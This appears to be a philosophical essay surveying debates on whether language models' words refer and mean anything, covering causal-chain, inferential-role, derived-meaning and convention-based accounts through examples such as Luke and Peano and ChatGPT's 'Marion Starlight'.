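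Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that human speakers have concepts that encode what their words stand for, and models don't. That is plausible for the sighted child's concept of green, but nothing inside Luke records which man "Peano" stands for. In discussing a similar case, they say that the reader acquired the concept from the page, can combine it with others in thought, and is disposed to express those thoughts with the name. A model also has inner states that it acquired from text, that it combines with other states, and that affect which names it produces. To deny that these states are concepts, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to return to their points about tokens, vectors and chance, or explain what gives a person's concept its content. If a person's concept gets its content from a history of learning, some of a model's states may have acquired content in training too.

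### Borrowing a name

Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke can talk about Peano because of the history of the name, not because of his beliefs, since his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Luke's message, there would be no such chain, so the trail wouldn't be about anyone. The text that a model learns from has the same kind of history as Luke's article. So receiving only strings of symbols doesn't stop a model's words from referring, because people have used those strings to refer.

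Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the way that Luke does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it doesn't, because borrowing a name requires an intention. They quote Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke says that to keep the old reference, you must intend to use the name as the person you heard it from did.

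The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the chain. It is less clear that continuing the chain also requires an intention, since a child who repeats a name she has just heard may not intend anything in particular about what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that she might need a "lightweight" intention to go along with her community, one she couldn't put into words. They leave open whether models have such intentions, noting that someone might think these require consciousness or goals of one's own. But they warn against holding models to a higher standard than we hold children.

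In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system can refer without intentions, to whatever was the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training text, then on their proposal a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

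This does look like a mistake in the principle as it stands. When a bank clerk says "Muhammad", she means the customer whose file she is reading, even if most of what she has heard about people with that name was about the boxer. So the theory should also count the information a system is using at the time, which for a model would include the customer's details in its prompt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection is that causes are everywhere and most effects don't represent their causes. This is an old problem for causal theories of content, and it affects theories of people's words as much as theories of a model's.

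### Starting from what users notice

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever no longer think we should begin with a theory of reference and check whether models satisfy it. Every such theory is controversial, they say, and nobody waits for the right one before accepting that people can talk about Paris. They turn the sceptic's argument round:

(1) ChatGPT can use words to talk about the world, as when it tells someone that Paris is the capital of France.

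(2) If it can do that, it is connected to the world in whatever way this requires.

(3) So it is connected to the world in that way.

The argument is valid, and a sceptic will reject (1). Cappelen and Dever reply that hundreds of millions of people, in billions of conversations, have found that ChatGPT understands and answers their questions. They think this far outweighs the reactions of a few theorists to "a weird little story about an octopus".

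Cappelen and Dever are right that the octopus story is weak evidence. But the number of conversations doesn't help if the same thing might be misleading everyone. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and the lines are still equal however many people see them that way. Cappelen and Dever argue elsewhere that users soon see through ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, but not through current models. A better performance might make the illusion stronger, though, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) answer in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even a consistently good conversation doesn't show that users are right about what lies behind it.

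Cappelen and Dever also use a parity argument. Critics say that a model's states have only derived intentionality, because those states get their meaning from our language. Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of Alex, who thinks to herself that quarks come in three colours. She can have this thought only because she learned the words from people who already used them to talk about quarks, so the intentionality of her thought looks derived as well.

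This is a better example than Dennett's survival machines, because Alex's thought depends on other people's thoughts rather than on genes, which have none. It supports the claim that some human thoughts get their content from other people's. Not all thoughts can get their content this way, or nobody could have been the first to think about quarks. Cappelen and Dever extend the claim to what Alex perceives, arguing that evolution shaped her senses to represent certain things. But the content of her perceptions is then derived only in the weaker sense that it has an outside source.

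### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning has to come from a connection to things. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. For example, we can't see prime numbers, but we understand "prime" through its relations to concepts such as "number" and "divide". Text contains a great deal of information about such relations. Piantadosi and Hill add that we have to examine how a model's inner states relate to one another to tell whether it has captured these relations, because we can't tell from its design, training data or training goal. If they are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't settle whether a model's words have meaning by citing how models split up text and learn to predict it.

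*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment on such relations. Researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small world laid out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. So it had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, and could apply this once a few examples showed how the world was oriented.

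Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that relations alone don't settle what a state is about. For example, if you accept two sentences, you may join them with "and", and if you accept the joined sentence, you may infer each part. A lamp with two switches in series has the same pattern, since it lights only when both are closed, but the circuit doesn't mean "and". They conclude that a model's "and" has its usual meaning only if the sentences it joins already mean something.

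A neuron that fires only when two others fire has this pattern too, so the point applies equally to people. Our "and" also needs something meaningful to join. In the country with red grass, people's writing relates "green" to "grass", "blood" and "red" just as ours does, but their "green" refers to a different colour. Role could therefore supply only the part of the meaning that the two countries share, though that may be the whole meaning of "and" or "prime".

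A model's concepts may also support fewer inferences than ours do. Someone who learns that A is B can usually tell you that B is A. But earlier models that had learned the name of a celebrity's parent often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent's name. They could do it when the prompt stated the relationship, so they could use the relation but hadn't stored it in both directions. People have similar lapses. Most of us can easily recite the alphabet forwards but not backwards.

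### Copies of sentences that nobody wrote

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine a page falling out of a biography of Shakespeare and blowing into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The photocopier has no intentions, but the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the writer of the original page used it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. Perhaps language models, like printing presses and libraries, pass on meaning without adding any.

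Unlike photocopiers, models write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a new sentence can get its meaning by copying. They compare two simple programs. One picks single words at random from a large body of text. If it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has a meaning, but the result is no more a sentence than a sand dune that happens to have the same shape. The other program takes a real sentence and replaces the names in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful, although perhaps nobody had ever written it. The difference is that the second program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

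Preserving grammar isn't enough to make a model's words meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsensical. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. Models produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would surely produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* to argue against this view. They argue that since a model would produce the same outputs after training on English*, it is sensitive only to patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. But a photocopier would also print the same marks from an English* book as from an identical-looking English one, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. So a process can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. Their better point is that a copier works because it changes nothing,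 whereas someone who copied a book by hand carelessly enough would lose its meaning. A model changes a great deal, so it matters how reliably it combines words in ways that make sense in the language of its training text.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the comparison with copying. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. Its answer described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed when the Reign of Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model can't have copied the reference along with the name.

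Perhaps the reference comes from other people's intentions. The model's makers might have intended all its outputs to count as English, just as the makers of a thermometer intend every reading to stand for a temperature, even those nobody has thought about. Lederman and Mahowald answer that one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. They find it odd that only the first team's model should produce meaningful text. That isn't so odd if the meaning is derived, since the same piece of metal can be a key for one person and a paperweight for another. Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that the user's intentions are necessary, because a random process might have produced the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.

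The simplest explanation, they suggest, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That intention would also predict the model's answers to further questions, such as where Marion Starlight went to school. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Anyone who gives that view some credence should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have them. Someone who rejects Dennett's view can accept that an inner state connected with Robespierre guides the answers and still ask whether that state is an intention.

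### Meaningful words without understanding

If a model's outputs mean nothing, we need to explain why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we treat the outputs as if a competent speaker had written them. They call the result "ersatz meaning", and think this pretence is useful because it often leads us to true beliefs. But someone who read the ants' trail as a report about a bat would learn nothing about any window, except by luck. People who follow a model's directions to New York University often get there, partly because the training text came from people who knew the way. That history connects the model's words with the city, whether or not a reader is pretending.

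Grindrod argues that much of the dispute has used the wrong kind of theory. Theories such as Dretske's and Fodor's explain how mental states get their content, and Grindrod doubts that predicting text gives a model any states that meet their conditions. A model trained on an artificial language that nobody had used to talk about anything would presumably become just as good at predicting the next token. But whether someone's *words* have meaning is a question for theories of language, which hold that words depend on a system that existed before the speaker did. People's intentions may have been needed to set up a convention but not for every later use of it.

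Grindrod gives two examples of such theories. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers deal with the thing named, can recognise it, and add to what people say about it. Consumers use the name by drawing on what they have heard. We are all now consumers of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice, so Grindrod has to drop that requirement.

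Grindrod also applies Millikan's account to words instead of inner states. People keep producing statements because statements often give hearers true beliefs, which is useful to both speaker and hearer. A new statement belongs to this lineage if that history helps to explain why it exists, regardless of its producer's inner states. The history helps to explain a model's output, though not the ants' trail, because training made the model sensitive to where and how people had used the words. Grindrod admits that words such as "that" are harder to account for, since people often settle what these words refer to by pointing or by what everyone present can see.

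If either account is right, we can accept that a model's word "Paris" refers to Paris without accepting that the model understands it. A railway station's automated system may join recorded phrases to announce that the train to Leeds is delayed. The announcement is false if the train is on time, so it has a meaning, but nobody supposes that the system understands anything about Leeds. Sceptics about a model's understanding therefore don't have to claim that its outputs are meaningless, and showing that the outputs have meaning isn't enough to show that the model has thoughts.

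Even if a language model's outputs were meaningless, its internal states could still represent something. A dog can see that its bowl is empty without using words. The small network that learned Othello has never written a sentence, but its internal states may be about the positions of the pieces.
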